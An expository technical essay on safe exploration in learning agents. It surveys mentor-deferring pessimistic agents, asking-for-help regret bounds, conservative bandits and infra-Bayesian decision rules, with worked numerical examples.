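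The safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have never happened before. For any such event, the designer can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, either the mentor causes it before the agent does or it never happens. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, observations can't give the agent more reason to reject the copy than to reject the true world. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else if any policy has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers.

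If w is the probability the agent initially gives to this copy, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. An agent that cautious would take a vast number of far-fetched models seriously. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control can help, because it raises the probability the agent gives to the true world before it starts to act.

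Their performance theorem shows that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided this event is also in the class the theorem covers. Like a quantilizer, it mostly improves on the mentor by choosing among things the mentor might do.

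### What the pessimist needs

Both theorems assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's real policy. The true rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, although the agent continues to believe that they could be zero. Without that minimum, the agent might keep deferring to the mentor forever. For the safety theorem, the models must be complex enough to detect the event that the agent should avoid causing. Running an agent with such a rich set of models would take far too much computation. The performance results also give no rate, so they don't show how long the agent will need the mentor.

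Without a mentor, the safety proof fails at its last step. At the start, a very pessimistic agent may find that every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Maximin then can't rank the policies, and the agent might break the tie by doing what the designer feared.

A mediocre mentor weakens both guarantees. The agent may learn to do only as well as the mentor, and the safety theorem stops protecting against an event once the mentor has caused it. If the mentor goes around the agency's fee once, the agent may follow that precedent. The theorem also covers good events as well as bad ones, so a pessimistic agent may not be the first to cure a disease.

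### Asking for help and measuring regret

Kosoy's own solution to the trap starts from regret. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how an advisor behaves in it. At intervals it draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded. If so, the action is safe, because Kosoy assumes the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what happens.

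The advisor must also have some minimum chance of taking the best action in every state, but it can otherwise perform poorly. If every action is safe, even an advisor that acts at random is enough. Under these assumptions, the agent approaches the performance of the best policy, whereas Cohen and Hutter guarantee only the mentor's level. If H is roughly the number of future steps the agent cares about, its total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegated actions at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Making H 16 times as large therefore multiplies the limit on regret by 8 and the limit on delegated actions by 2.

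The guarantee is less useful than these rates suggest because it weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the regret bound is meaningless until H exceeds a trillion steps. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, but an agent in the real world hardly ever sees the same state twice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. If the mentor's action in one situation was safe, copying it in another adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the agent's chance.

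Similarity between situations is not enough by itself for the agent to avoid catastrophe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret provably approaches 1, so in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the right action for each one independently.

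Suppose there are a million rounds spread over 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks in 1,000 sections. It guesses in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong choice adds an average risk of one in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. In each round, the agent predicts the mentor's action and checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks for help. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the similarity check keeps the risk from each one small. As the number of rounds grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink toward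 zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this first result, which covers only survival, to total reward in worlds with traps and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor run separately from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids loses reward in every later round. If the total chance of leaving the mentor's path is r, the agent loses at most about rT over T rounds. The average loss per round is therefore at most about r, which shrinks as T grows.

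| | When the agent asks | What it guarantees | How often it asks | What the mentor must be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | Probably no unprecedented event, and eventually at least the mentor's value | Probability falls to zero at an unknown rate | Safe, and as good as the designer wants the agent to be |
| Kosoy | The advisor might never take the planned action | Total regret against the best policy of order H^(3/4) | Order H^(1/4) times | Never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally |
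| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The situation is unfamiliar, plus some random checks | Extra risk of catastrophe shrinks to zero | A shrinking share of rounds | Almost always safe |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Average reward approaches at least the mentor's | A shrinking share of rounds | Any quality, but the agent may only match it |

In both papers, Plaut and colleagues bound baseline regret, measured against the mentor. An agent that always asked the mentor for help would have no such regret, so the limit on questions forces the agent to learn.

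The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks slowly. In the 2025 paper, both the number of questions and the total regret grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, with one dimension and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds. With ten dimensions, it asks in more than half, and reaching 1% would take about 10^44 rounds. Starting with a record of the mentor's past decisions could reduce this considerably.

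The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that can do this. The 2024 paper suggests that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to deploy the agent.

### Exploring on a budget

An agent without a mentor can still explore cautiously if its mistakes are recoverable and it has a reliable default. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The agent's total earnings must always be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned by then. This constraint relaxes baseline regret by allowing a limited shortfall.

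Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round, no action earns less than 0, and α is 0.1. The agent needs an average of 0.45 per round, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to its budget. After nine such rounds, it can earn nothing for one round without its average falling below 0.45.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm first picks the action with the highest plausible reward. It plays that action only if, on a pessimistic estimate, the budget would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it plays the default. With high probability, the algorithm satisfies the constraint throughout, but it incurs extra regret of order K/(αμ₀), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives and μ₀ is the default's average reward. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulations with α = 0.1, their algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint.

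A cautious agent can still be slow to start exploring. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that a related algorithm was often over-conservative in practice because it played the default for a very long time before exploring. For tasks with many steps, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that no learner can guarantee that its actual rewards never fall below the baseline's, so the paper compares them with the baseline's expected reward.

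The budget is a poor safeguard against catastrophe. If one action could lose 100, the agent in the example would have enough budget to take it after about 2,000 rounds with the default, and the constraint would then permit a trespass that the agency will never forgive. In a trap, the agent would fall short by another 0.45 every round, so no finite budget would be enough. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, under which each action must earn at least a share 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so earlier rewards can't make up for a disastrous action. To learn anything, the agent has to infer the rewards of new actions from those of similar ones, which the paper makes possible by assuming that rewards depend linearly on an action's features.

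### Hypotheses that leave things out

Cohen and Hutter's theorems and Kosoy's delegation theorem require the true world to be one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption will often be false, because the real world is more complex than any model an agent could hold. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a hypothesis that every second bit in an endless sequence is zero, with the other bits left unspecified. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description.

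The agent has a prior probability for each hypothesis, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open. It chooses the policy with the highest average of these worst-case values. This is maxmin expected utility with a particular kind of set of probability distributions. It is less pessimistic than it sounds because the agent can learn which hypotheses are true and use them.

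The agent's behavior therefore depends a good deal on how a designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses. In the database example, suppose G and B are separate hypotheses with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Asking which world is real has an expected value of 8.5, after subtracting 1 for asking, compared with 4.5 for acting at once, so the agent asks. If a single hypothesis instead leaves open whether the world is G or B, the agent follows plain maximin and does nothing.

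If the agent updated each distribution in a set separately, it would also become dynamically inconsistent, as in the example of the urn with 90 balls. Kosoy and Appel replaced the sets with more general mathematical objects so that the agent's plans stay consistent after it learns something.

Regret enters the theory only as a measure of learning. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret under a hypothesis as

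T × (highest worst-case reward per round under the hypothesis) − (total reward the agent earns),

and take the largest value over all the ways the world could behave without contradicting the hypothesis. Suppose a true hypothesis says that action a earns between 0.6 and 0.9 per round and action b between 0.2 and 1. Its benchmark is 0.6, so an agent that earns 600 in 1,000 rounds has no regret, even if b would have earned 1,000. That is a low bar. But if the agent's list also contains a true hypothesis that b always earns at least 0.95, low regret requires it to earn nearly 950.

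### Why not use minimax regret as the rule?

Kosoy objects to minimax expected regret as a decision rule for learning agents for two reasons. The first is that its closest counterpart in learning theory compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight, and no algorithm can keep this kind of regret low in general when tasks have many steps. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) supports this with a proof. For tasks of 40 steps, the regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of attempts until the agent has made about a trillion of them.

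*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example in which no agent can avoid high regret. An opponent makes a series of random moves, and the agent earns 1 if it matches the last one. Over 1,000 games of 40 moves, any agent earns about 500. A policy built in hindsight to play the final move that followed each sequence of earlier moves earns 1,000, so the agent's regret is about 500. The same paper shows that regret can stay low when the set of comparison policies or the set of possible opponents is small enough.

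An agent's regret also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If "the opponent moves at random" is a single hypothesis, the best policy for it also earns 500, so the agent has no regret. If every possible series of moves is a separate hypothesis, every policy has a very large maximum regret, and minimax regret can barely distinguish good learners from bad ones, much as in the mazes that ended in an unmarked fork. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem by comparing the agent's performance with the worst-case value of a whole hypothesis.

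Kosoy's second objection is that hindsight regret assumes an environment that doesn't react to the agent. Suppose an agency permanently bars anyone who evades its fee. An agent earns 5 a day if it pays the fee and would earn 10 on a day it evaded it. Hindsight regret holds the agency's behaviour fixed, so it counts a loss of 5 for every day the agent pays, even though the agency would have barred the agent after the first evasion.

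An agent that applies Savage's rule to whole policies avoids this mistake, because V(π, θ) already includes the agency's reaction. But if the hypothesis set contains environments that react permanently and in opposite ways, the agent faces Kosoy's trap again, and no learner can keep its regret low in all of them. The objections are therefore strong reasons not to judge a learner by hindsight, but weaker reasons to reject minimax regret for an agent with a short list of well-chosen hypotheses. Halpern and Leung's weighted regret is one attempt to add learning to that version of the rule.

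Appel and Kosoy's results show that their alternative can work in principle. For tasks with a limited number of states, their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the best earlier bound grew with the number of attempts to the power 2/3. Over a million attempts, ignoring other factors, that means a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not yet known whether an efficient one can match it.

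Each attempt in these tasks also starts from the same state, so a mistake in one attempt does not trap the agent in the next. Kosoy treats traps and incomplete hypotheses as separate problems. An infra-Bayesian agent facing an irreversible choice would still need an advisor or some other way to know which action is safe.
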